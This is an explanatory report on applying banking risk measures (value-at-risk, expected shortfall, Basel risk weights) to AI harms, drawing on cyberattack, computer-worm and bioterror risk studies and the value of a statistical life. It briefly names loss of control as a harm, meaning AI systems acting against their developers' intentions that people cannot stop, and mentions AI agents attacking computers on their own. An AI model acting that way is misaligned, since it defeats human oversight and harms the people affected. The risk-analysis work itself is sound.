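# Can AI harms be expressed as monetary loss distributions for risk measurement?

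## What do value-at-risk, expected shortfall and risk weights require of a loss?

Bank regulators require every bank to hold capital, the bank's own funds, which absorb losses before depositors, other creditors or the public have to. They set the amount using statistical measures of risk, which are based on a range of possible monetary losses and the probability of each. Several proposals would put developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, under similar rules. A regulator following the banking model would first have to express the harms of AI in money. This is routine for some harms, but it is doubtful that it makes sense for others.

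Most AI harms fall into four kinds. In a cyberattack, a person using an AI system, or an AI agent acting on its own, breaks into computers, and the victims lose data and business and have to pay for repairs. Mass-casualty misuse is a person using AI to help kill many people, for instance with a biological weapon. Epistemic damage is harm to people's ability to form true beliefs, trust reliable sources and deliberate together. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Invoices record much of the damage from a cyberattack but very little of the damage from the other three.

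### From a range of losses to one number

A loss distribution is the range of losses that could occur over a period, usually a year, together with the probability of each. Two things generate it: the frequency of harmful events, and their severity, which is the size of the loss when one happens. Call the loss in a given year L. Risk managers compress its distribution into a few figures. The simplest is the mean, which adds up every possible loss multiplied by its probability. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that L will not exceed with a chosen probability q, such as 99%:

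VaR(q) = the smallest amount x for which the probability that L ≤ x is at least q

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases beyond that probability, so that with q at 99% it averages over the worst 1%:

ES(q) = 1/(1 − q) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from q to 1

Both formulas can be used outside banking. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes them for businesses that use an AI system for one step of a workflow and want to know how the overall risk changes.

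Suppose that an AI developer faces the following losses over a year. The figures are imaginary.

| Loss in the year | Probability | Contribution to the mean | Part of the worst 1% | Contribution to the 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | $0 | none | $0 |
| $10 million | 4% | $0.4 million | 0.5 points | $5 million |
| $100 million | 0.4% | $0.4 million | 0.4 points | $40 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million | 0.1 points | $1 billion |
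| Total | 100% | $10.8 million | 1 point | $1.045 billion |

The mean loss is $10.8 million. The 99% VaR is $10 million, because the chance of losing nothing is 95.5%, below 99%, while the chance of losing $10 million or less is 99.5%. The 99% ES is $1.045 billion, about a hundred times the VaR. All three figures are correct for the same developer in the same year.

The developer usually loses nothing, and in 99.5% of years it loses less than its mean annual loss of $10.8 million. An event with a probability of one in a thousand accounts for $10 million of that mean, so the mean alone is a poor guide to a typical year.

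VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. If the worst loss rises from $10 billion to $1 trillion, the 99% VaR stays at $10 million, but the mean rises to about $1 billion and the ES to about $100 billion.

ES does respond to the size of the worst losses, but it depends heavily on the probability of the $10 billion loss, which is the least certain number in the table. If an analyst doubles that probability to 0.2%, and takes the difference from the years without loss, ES nearly doubles from $1.045 billion to $2.044 billion. Checking a probability that small against experience would require several thousand years of records. Because ES is an average, it also describes any actual year poorly, since this developer loses either $10 billion or at most $100 million.

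The exact definition of ES matters when losses can take only a few values, as they do here. The glossary to the banking standards of the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements) describes ES as an average of all potential losses exceeding the VaR. Taken literally, that covers only the losses of $100 million and $10 billion, which make up half of the worst 1%, and the average is $2.08 billion. Averaging every loss of at least $10 million instead includes all of the $10 million years, which have a 4% probability, and gives $240 million. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) showed that such shortcuts can lose the mathematical properties for which people prefer ES. The integral above keeps those properties for any distribution because it counts exactly 1% of probability, which here includes half a percentage point of the $10 million years.

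VaR and ES do not require losses to be measured in money. To find a VaR, an analyst only has to rank outcomes from mild to severe, so deaths or days of lost electricity would work as well as dollars. For a mean or an ES, the analyst must also know how many times worse one outcome is than another, because both involve averaging. But even ranking is hard when the outcomes differ in kind. For example, a misused model might kill 200 people in one year, and half a country might stop believing its election results in another. An analyst who cannot say which year is worse cannot compute a VaR that covers both.

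### Expected loss, unexpected loss and the risk weight

Capital rules convert measured risk into an amount of capital that a bank must hold. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards, set out the arithmetic for loans in its *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, banks with permission to use it supply their own estimates of how risky each borrower is.

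The calculation begins with the expected loss on a loan:

EL = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, EAD (exposure at default) is the amount outstanding at that point, and LGD (loss given default) is the fraction of that amount the bank does not recover. The expected loss is the product of the three, so a one-year loan of $100 million to a large company with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45% has an expected loss of $450,000. Banks treat this as an ordinary cost of lending and cover it through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside.

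Capital covers unexpected losses, the Basel Committee's term for losses above the expected level. Banks know that such losses will occur now and then, but not when or how large they will be, and no bank can charge enough interest to cover all of them. Holding capital against the loss of every loan at once would be wasteful, so the rule requires only enough to cover the distance from the mean loss to the 99.9% VaR. A bank's losses should then exceed its capital about once in a thousand years. The committee chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates.

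For a one-year loan, the capital requirement K, as a fraction of the exposure, is:

K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD

N is the standard normal distribution function, G is its inverse, and R is a correlation that measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy. The term with N converts the ordinary probability of default into the probability of default in an economy so bad that it comes once in a thousand years. For the example loan, the committee's formula puts R at about 0.19, and the probability of default rises from 1% to about 14%. The bank would expect to lose $6.31 million in that economy. It has already covered $450,000 of this, so the capital requirement is $5.86 million.

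A risk weight expresses the same result as a multiplier on the size of the exposure. Risk-weighted assets equal 12.5 × K × EAD, where 12.5 is the reciprocal of the 8% minimum capital ratio. In this example they are about $73 million, so the loan has a risk weight of 73%, and the required capital is 8% of $73 million. A safer loan of the same size would have a lower risk weight and require less capital.

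Money enters the calculation only through EAD, because PD and LGD are plain decimals. The current standard, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, requires banks to state EAD in a currency. This is easy for a loan, because the contract states an amount and the bank cannot lose more than it is owed. A released AI model has no face value. A regulator could use its training cost or revenue instead, but the damage from the model could exceed either figure.

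When losses are few and large, VaR can also be lower than the mean loss or jump with a small change in the confidence level. For the AI developer in the table, the 99% VaR is $10 million and the mean is $10.8 million, so a rule that set capital at VaR minus the mean would require none. At 99.9%, the VaR is $100 million and the gap is $89.2 million. At 99.91%, the VaR is $10 billion. Such jumps are rare for a bank with thousands of small loans. The Basel formula assumes a bank of that sort, in which individual borrowers' losses average out and only the state of the economy matters. A portfolio of a few AI developers, each exposed to a few enormous losses, does not fit that assumption.

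Banks that use their own models measure losses on traded securities with ES. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the level at 97.5% and requires banks to calibrate the figure to their portfolio's worst twelve months in a record going back to at least 2007. (The developer in the table would have a 97.5% ES of $424 million, less than half the 99% figure, because the average includes more of the $10 million years.) Where there is too little data on a source of risk to model it, the bank must construct a stress scenario. If its supervisor doesn't accept the scenario, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. That is a sensible fallback for a bond, which can't fall below zero, but the maximum loss from loss of control is hard even to describe.

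Regulators are still changing these rules. In March 2026 the US agencies proposed changes to how the rules capture credit, market and operational risk (OCC, *Agencies Request Comment on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). The largest banks would run one set of risk-based calculations instead of the current two. Anyone proposing to copy "the bank rules" for AI therefore has to specify which version, and whether to follow the treatment of loans or of traded securities.

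### Subtracting capital and adding up risks

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that any sensible measure of financial risk should have, and calls a measure "coherent" if it has all four. A portfolio that never does worse than another must not count as riskier. Doubling every position must double the risk. Adding cash to a portfolio must lower its risk by exactly the amount added. And the risk of two portfolios together must never exceed the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity.

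The property about adding money connects a risk measure to capital. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which examines how much of bank regulation carries over to AI agents, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) state this property as a rule that one unit of capital offsets one unit of loss. If the developer in the table sets aside $45 million, its 99% ES falls from $1.045 billion to $1 billion. The subtraction works because both figures are in dollars. Subtracting $45 million from 300 deaths would first require putting a dollar value on a death. A VaR in deaths is therefore a valid statistic, but a regulator cannot use it alone to set a capital requirement.

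VaR fails the subadditivity condition. Acerbi and Tasche give an example with two risky bonds that never default in the same year. If each bond has a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million in a year, either bond alone has a 99% VaR of zero, because it loses nothing in 99.2% of years. Together they have a 1.6% chance of losing $100 million, so their 99% VaR is $100 million, which is more than the sum of their separate VaRs. By contrast, each bond has a 99% ES of $80 million, and the pair has an ES of $100 million, which is less than the $160 million sum. Acerbi and Tasche show that ES is subadditive in general and also meets the other three conditions.

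This failure would create a loophole for AI developers. If a regulator based capital requirements on 99% VaR, a developer with two hazardous products could put each in its own subsidiary and report zero risk for each.

Some economists argue that subadditivity should not be a universal rule, because a merger can create contagion risks that did not exist while the firms were separate. Subadditivity requires only that the measured risk of a combination be no greater than the sum of the separate measured risks, so combining risks may not reduce the total. Nagaraj and Lee argue that when many AI agents run on one model, a fault in that model reaches all of them at once, so adding agents does little to spread the risk.

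### A price, a probability and a bearer

A capital rule can apply to a harm as it does to a loan only if the harm has a price and a probability, and someone can bear the loss.

The price is the sum of money that stands for the harm in the loss distribution, and somebody has to choose it when the harm has no market price. Nagaraj and Lee think this cannot be done defensibly for AI agents. A single session with an agent may expose customer records, misdirect funds and break a compliance rule, and they think any exchange rate between the three would only hide a value judgement inside a constant. Any such rate is a value judgement, but regulators cannot avoid making one, since anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing leaks and how much on preventing fraud has already traded them off. Nagaraj and Lee also object that holding capital presupposes that a later payment can make good the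 loss, and some harms are irreversible. This objection is harder to answer. It is only partly true of stolen data, because compensation covers much of what the victims suffer. It is almost wholly true of deaths, since a fund can pay the families but cannot compensate the dead.

A bank estimates the probability of default from long records of borrowers who did and did not repay. Cyberattacks have also left records, but attackers adapt to defences, so past frequencies are a weaker guide to future attacks than to future defaults. Nagaraj and Lee take this as a reason to plan against a whole set of possible attackers rather than rely on one estimated distribution. Loss of control, meaning that people are permanently unable to stop an AI system, has no record of past cases.

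The bearer is the institution whose capital would absorb the loss. When a borrower defaults, the bank that made the loan takes the loss and holds the capital meant to absorb it. With AI, the developer's own loss (the private loss) can be a small part of the total loss to everyone (the social loss). If a cyberattack costs hospitals $10 billion and the developer $50 million in settlements, a capital rule based on the developer's accounts covers only the $50 million. In the worst cases of loss of control, there might be no developer, insurer or government left to pay.

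## How is a monetary loss distribution for an AI harm built?

Cyberattacks are the easiest AI harm to express in money because they leave invoices and a record of past cases. If analysts can't build a usable loss distribution for cyberattacks, they are unlikely to build one for other AI harms.

One of the first detailed attempts comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

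### Six steps from scenario to distribution

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of the three yield 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the SaferAI team kept nine. The team favoured attacks with a long record and dropped implausible pairings, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. The nine include invoice fraud by amateurs, ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small and large firms, sabotage of electric utilities, and espionage by states.

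Next, the team splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The first three give the frequency of losses, and the fourth gives their severity. The team counts an attempt as successful only if every step works, so the probability of success is the product of the steps' success rates. In the ransomware scenario for small firms, four of the steps have estimated success rates of 65%, 90%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 42%. The remaining steps lower the probability to 6.4%.

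The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is the value of every factor in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. The team draws these estimates from crime surveys, police reports and security companies' data, and a cybersecurity specialist reviews each model. To test the review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it out. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer.

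The fourth step is to find something measurable that rises as AI improves. The team uses two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty so that it can describe an AI system by the hardest task it can solve.

Experts then translate that ability into the four factors. They are typically asked, for example, how many groups would attempt an attack if AI could solve every task up to a certain one. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The team asked each of them for 50 estimates (ten quantities at five levels of AI ability), with a low and a high value around each estimate. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them, a procedure called a Delphi panel. This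 took so much work that the team did it for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, it instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to answer as five different security specialists.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The team fits a probability distribution to each expert's low, high and best estimates for each factor. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a distribution of annual losses.

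### Ransomware against small firms, in numbers

The scenario that the human experts worked on concerns criminal groups of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues give these baseline values, without AI:

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
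| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over victims who pay and who don't | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

With the most likely values, ten groups make 2,000 attempts a year in total. At a success rate of 6.4%, 128 attempts succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million, so the annual loss is about $102 million.

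These inputs are rougher than they look. The team assumes that there are 700 ransomware crews and multiplies by a series of fractions to get ten. One fraction is the share of crews that steal data as well as lock it. The team uses 40%, but published figures run from about 30% to 96%, partly because they measure different things. At 96%, the annual loss would be nearly $250 million. The 200 attempts are also a compromise, between the 150 that ten people could plausibly manage and two higher estimates. One of the higher estimates is based on about 35 successes per crew each year, which the team infers from court cases and similar evidence. But 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate produce only about 13 successes.

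The ranges matter more than any of these choices. With the success rate fixed at 6.4%, the loss is $1.7 million if every factor in the table takes its low value and $2.4 billion if every factor takes its high value. Both extremes are very unlikely, because independent factors rarely all come out low or all high. A rough calculation assumes that the number of groups, the attempts and the damage per attack each follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The 5th percentile of the annual loss is then about $7 million and the 95th about $600 million. The median is about $64 million, and the mean is about $160 million because the high values pull it up. The $102 million found by multiplying the most likely values is therefore neither the median nor the mean.

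SaferAI's own simulation uses differently shaped distributions and varies the success rate as well. For the same scenario with AI in the attackers' hands, 100,000 draws from the simulated experts' estimates gave these annual losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
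| AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For late-2025 AI, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. Murray and colleagues measure AI's effect by comparing means, which can differ even though the most likely value hardly differs from the $102 million baseline. Human experts expected much larger increases than simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed fairly well on probabilities, with the simulated experts' estimates within 6% of the humans' on average. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower.

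Late-2025 AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in invoice fraud. It lowered the expected loss from espionage and from ransomware against large firms, but this is partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and where the baseline range was very lopsided, trimming the top was enough to reduce the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and this artefact supports their advice.

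### Attackers and defenders adapt

A product of four factors leaves out how people respond to one another. If AI doubles the success rate, the estimated loss doubles. But a higher success rate would also attract more criminals, and if their number rose by half, the loss would triple. Firms might then install updates faster and keep better backups. If that brought the success rate back to its original level, the loss would be one and a half times what it was at first.

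The police respond too. In February 2024 they disrupted LockBit, which had been the most active ransomware group in the world in 2022. The average ransom its partners collected fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues concede that they do not model the link between the success rate and the number of attackers. This matters less than it might, because the experts estimate the number of attackers separately for each level of AI ability and can allow for the criminals that level would attract. SaferAI's reply about defenders is that they will probably adopt AI more slowly than attackers, and that modellers can add defences later. This is reasonable for a forecast of the next twelve months, but it is a weaker basis for a capital rule, which would stay in force for years while firms improved their defences.

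### An uncertain average is not a spread of yearly losses

A more basic problem with computing VaR from these results is that VaR and ES require the probability of each possible loss in a given year. SaferAI's distribution instead describes how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss. Murray and colleagues explain that all the randomness in the simulation represents gaps in knowledge, not chance variation from year to year.

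Suppose the experts all agreed that the average loss was exactly $100 million a year. Attackers might cause $100 million of damage every year, or $10 billion once a century and nothing in between. SaferAI's method would output a single spike at $100 million in either case, but the 99% expected shortfall (ES) would be $100 million in the first case and $10 billion in the second.

If 128 ransomware attacks on small firms succeed in an average year and the attacks are independent, the number in any one year typically differs from the average by only about 9%. It could differ much more if one software flaw exposed many firms at the same time. Sabotage of a large power grid might happen once in several decades, so a regulator can learn almost nothing about any single year from the average.

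Statisticians address this with a two-level simulation. An outer loop draws the factors, as SaferAI does now, and an inner loop uses them to simulate a year's attacks one by one. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension but left it out to keep the first version simple. They also warn that their method probably underestimates the total where rare, enormous losses are possible, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

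### A value-at-risk without the worst years

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) calculates a VaR for a company that uses AI. In the example, criminals tamper with the data behind a system that ranks people, so that it favours men over women. This happens between one and ten times a year, most likely five. Each incident most likely costs $4,000 in lost productivity and, about 80% of the time, another $8,000 in fines and judgments. Five incidents would therefore cost about $52,000. A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs gives a mean annual loss of $55,884, a 10th percentile of $30,743 and a 90th percentile of $87,879.

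Enríquez considers both ends of this distribution unstable and so discards everything below the 10th percentile and above the 90th. The paper presents the 95th percentile of what remains, $81,589, as the "AI-VaR".

This figure is lower than the 90th percentile of the full distribution, which is impossible for a true 95% VaR. The cut leaves only the middle 80% of simulated years, so the 95th percentile of what remains is the 86th percentile of the full distribution (10% + 0.95 × 80% = 86%). The company should expect to lose more than $81,589 in about one year in seven, rather than the one in twenty that a 95% VaR implies. Raising the confidence level would not help much, because even at 100% the figure would be at most $87,879.

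VaR is meant to measure losses in bad years, but the cut removes those years. If each of the 100 worst simulated years had cost a billion dollars, the AI-VaR would still be $81,589. The error matters little in this example because the inputs cap the annual loss at $220,000. It would matter much more for the imaginary AI developer described earlier, which loses nothing in 95.5% of years and $10 billion in one year out of a thousand. After the same cut, its VaR would be zero at every confidence level.

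Running more simulations makes estimates of extreme losses more stable. Only 50 of 1,000 runs lie beyond the 95th percentile, but a computer can do a million runs of a model this simple in seconds.

### The probability of a $10 billion worm

Another approach is to ask experts directly about extreme losses. Halstead and Righetti (2026) did this at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which covers worms that lock or destroy data. A worm is malware that spreads between computers by itself. They estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, and that worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because its code contained an accidental off switch.

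Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. Some were cybersecurity experts, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Respondents estimated the risk for 2026 in two scenarios. In one, AI would not improve any further. In the other, AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop, in three months of full-time work, the rare and powerful kind of exploit that such worms depend on. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. By default, respondents were asked to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

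With the more capable AI, the median estimated probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built a model from attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the potential damage. They used it to estimate that expected damage from the first major worm alone would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

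The tripled probability is more useful for VaR than anything in SaferAI's output, because the chance of losing at least $10 billion in a year is a point on the loss distribution. If that chance rose from 4% to 12% (invented figures), the 95% VaR for worm damage would rise from below $10 billion to at least $10 billion. Asking similar questions about losses of $1 billion and $100 billion would give a rough outline of the upper part of the distribution.

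The survey was small, and Halstead and Righetti treat its results as accurate only to an order of magnitude. The results also assume that AI reaches a certain ability, so a regulator would need the probability of that happening to turn them into a forecast. That has been hard to predict. The median expert expected AI to reach the ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected 2029. In 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits than its predecessors, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative. A capital requirement based on those forecasts would have been out of date within a year.

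The survey also included a question about giving trusted defenders access to a new model four months before everyone else. The median respondents thought this would reduce the risk, but several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders to adapt. Their doubts lend some support to SaferAI's decision to leave defenders out of a short-term forecast.

### Finding AI's share of $500 billion

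To check such estimates against events, an analyst needs to know how much cybercrime already costs. Existing estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 of them and builds a new one from surveys of victims. In the new estimate, individuals lose about $200 billion a year, a figure scaled up from a US survey. Businesses lose about another $200 billion, including the cost of responding to attacks, a figure based on a UK government survey. Extra spending on defence adds about $100 billion. The total is about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

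An interval that wide makes any claim about AI's contribution hard to interpret. A 20% increase would add $100 billion of damage at the central estimate, but $20 billion at the bottom of the interval and $200 billion at the top. An extra $100 billion of damage could be a 10% rise from the top of the interval or a doubling from the bottom.

An increase could be detected despite the wide interval if the same surveys made the same errors every year, because the errors would largely cancel in year-to-year comparisons. But many victims never report their losses, definitions of cybercrime change, and measurements are inconsistent. GovAI concludes that a gradual increase caused by AI cannot be seen directly in the data. Even if losses clearly rose, it would be unclear how much of the rise was due to AI, since criminals' other tools and the number of potential victims change over the same years.

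A single scenario is even harder to check against the total. SaferAI's figure of $102 million for ransomware against small firms is 0.02% of a $500 billion total, so it could grow tenfold without noticeably changing the total. The total also includes defence spending, so if firms reacted to AI by buying more protection, measured damage would rise even if that protection stopped every additional attack.

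### What the dollar figure leaves out

Some of the dollars counted as damage are not losses to society. A ransom, for example, is a loss to the firm that pays it but income for the criminals. Ransoms make up about a fifth of the damage per attack in the ransomware example. Whether to count them depends on whose loss the distribution describes. The same question affects Enríquez's calculation, which counts the company's fines but includes the harm to people the system ranks unfairly only to the extent that regulators fine the company for it.

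GovAI leaves stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security out of its total because they are hard to measure. SaferAI does model espionage, using the theft of missile and aircraft designs as its example, but a dollar figure for the damage is a poor measure of what a rival military gains from the designs.

The most serious omission is injury and death. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people, but say they count only economic harm for simplicity. Their scenario for a large electric utility, in which about a million customers lose power, includes the economic cost of the blackout but not the deaths of patients whose hospitals or home medical equipment fail. To include these deaths, the team would have to put a price on each one.

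## Can deaths from AI misuse be priced with the value of a statistical life?

Governments put a price on deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. US agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* calls the most important single economic parameter in evaluating government regulations. The VSL is the obvious candidate for converting deaths from AI misuse into dollars.

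### What people pay to avoid small risks

Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, so on average one of them will die. If each would pay $1,420 to remove the risk, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is their value of a statistical life (VSL). *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the US Department of Transportation keeps up to date, gives the same amount as the current official figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

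Economists infer such payments mainly from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe jobs that need similar skills. If a worker accepts an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death for an extra $1,420 a year, the implied VSL is $14.2 million. Studies compare many workers and use statistics to separate the effect of fatal risk from the effects of other factors, such as education and non-fatal injuries. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) relies on one such study, by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, which combined records of deaths at work with data on pay and found a VSL of $4.7 million in 1997 dollars. After adjusting for inflation and rising incomes, the paper recommends $6.5 million in 2008 dollars, with a 95% confidence interval of $5.1 million to $8.2 million.

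The alternative is to survey people, for example by asking how much they would pay for a treatment that lowers their risk of a certain illness. A survey can cover any kind of death, including kinds that no job involves, but the payments are hypothetical. Respondents also tend to give similar answers for risks of very different sizes. If people would pay $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk and also $500 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, the first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and the second implies $50 million.

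Wage studies leave much room for judgement too. Robinson and colleagues list four reviews, each drawing on some 25 to 30 US wage studies, many of them the same. The reviews' best estimates range from $2.0 million to $11.1 million in 2008 dollars. The Department of Transportation (DOT) chose $9.1 million in 2013 and told analysts to test their results with $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well (*Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*, 2013). Growth in prices and incomes has since raised the central figure to $14.2 million, and the same growth would raise the test values to about $8.1 million and $20.1 million. Even a single agency may use two values. The air office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used its own VSL from 2004 to 2008, while the agency's drinking-water rules kept the standard one, according to its guidelines for economic analysis (EPA 2024).

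The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a price for small risks spread over many people, when nobody knows in advance which of them will die. Someone who would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not agree to be killed for $14.2 million, and a government may spend far more than that to rescue one trapped miner. This matters for a loss distribution because the victims of an attack are statistical only until it happens, and the courts and legislatures that then decide on compensation for identified people need not follow the VSL.

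### From 100,000 deaths to an annual loss

At $14.2 million each, 100,000 deaths come to $1.42 trillion. The low and high test values give about $0.8 trillion and $2 trillion.

To get from there to an expected annual loss, an analyst needs a probability. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimates appear below, with each epidemic counted as exactly 100,000 deaths. Expected shortfall (ES) is again the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

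| Scenario | Probability in the year | Expected annual loss | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | $4.3 billion | $426 billion |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | $21.3 billion | $1.42 trillion |
| AI gives half of non-experts an advanced laboratory skill | 1.25% | $17.8 billion | $1.42 trillion |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | $5.7 billion | $568 billion |

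The 1.5% estimate applies if AI has an ability that most participants did not expect before 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 model already had that ability in April 2025. The 1.5% estimate therefore describes the present better than the baseline does. The safeguards in the last row are keeping model weights private, protecting models against users who try to trick them into helping, and legally requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards are worth about $12 billion a year.

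The 99% VaR for this harm alone is zero in the baseline and $1.42 trillion once AI matches the virologists, because the probability then exceeds 1%. With safeguards, it returns to zero. A capital rule based on VaR would therefore require either no capital or more than a trillion dollars for this harm, depending on the median opinion of 46 people.

The death toll is the least reliable number in the multiplication. The survey question covered every epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, so 100,000 is a minimum. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) modelled epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups and put the likely toll at 2.5 million, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. Using 2.5 million deaths with the 1.5% probability gives an expected loss of $532 billion a year, 25 times the figure in the table.

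Righetti estimates that AI able to coach attackers in both laboratory work and planning would raise the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti prices the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million each. The Department of Transportation's VSL would bring the total to $170 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave lower median estimates, with an increase of about 6,000 deaths, or $85 billion at the department's VSL.

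For the scenario with AI, Righetti's 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year, or $17 billion to $4.3 trillion. The figure of 14,000 is the median of the simulated results. If the results are roughly lognormal, the mean is nearly 60,000 deaths, or more than $800 billion a year. The ends of Righetti's range differ by a factor of about 250, while the official test values for the VSL differ by a factor of 2.5, so agreeing on a VSL would reduce the uncertainty in the annual loss only slightly.

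### Is a death in a catastrophe worth the same as a death on the road?

Multiplying expected deaths by a VSL gives the same loss for a small chance of many deaths as for a certainty of fewer, if the expected toll is the same. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, illustrate this with three hypothetical hazards from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the last is certain to kill 200. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths, so at $14.2 million per death each has an expected loss of $2.84 billion. Sunstein would deal with the possible 200 million deaths first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the US population is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

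Economists call this preference catastrophe aversion. Given two hazards with the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse person picks the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. However, of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show people preferring the more catastrophic option, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one survey about the London Underground, 67% of respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

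A regulator should be careful about copying these preferences. Most of the questions concerned fewer than 1,000 people, and the wording changes the answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 78% of respondents chose to gamble with 600 lives when the options were described as deaths, but 72% chose the safe option when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. One proposed explanation for the preferences is that people are too numb to feel the difference between 10,000 deaths and 20,000. Such numbness is a fact about human emotions, so it is a poor reason to give the later deaths a lower price.

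A preference for shared risks can also be reasonable. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they split up, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all four die, and otherwise nobody does. The expected toll is one death either way, but flying together seems kinder. The US president and vice-president, however, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. A large epidemic is more like losing both leaders, since it could also disable hospitals and governments. An analyst can enter those losses separately, without raising the price of each death.

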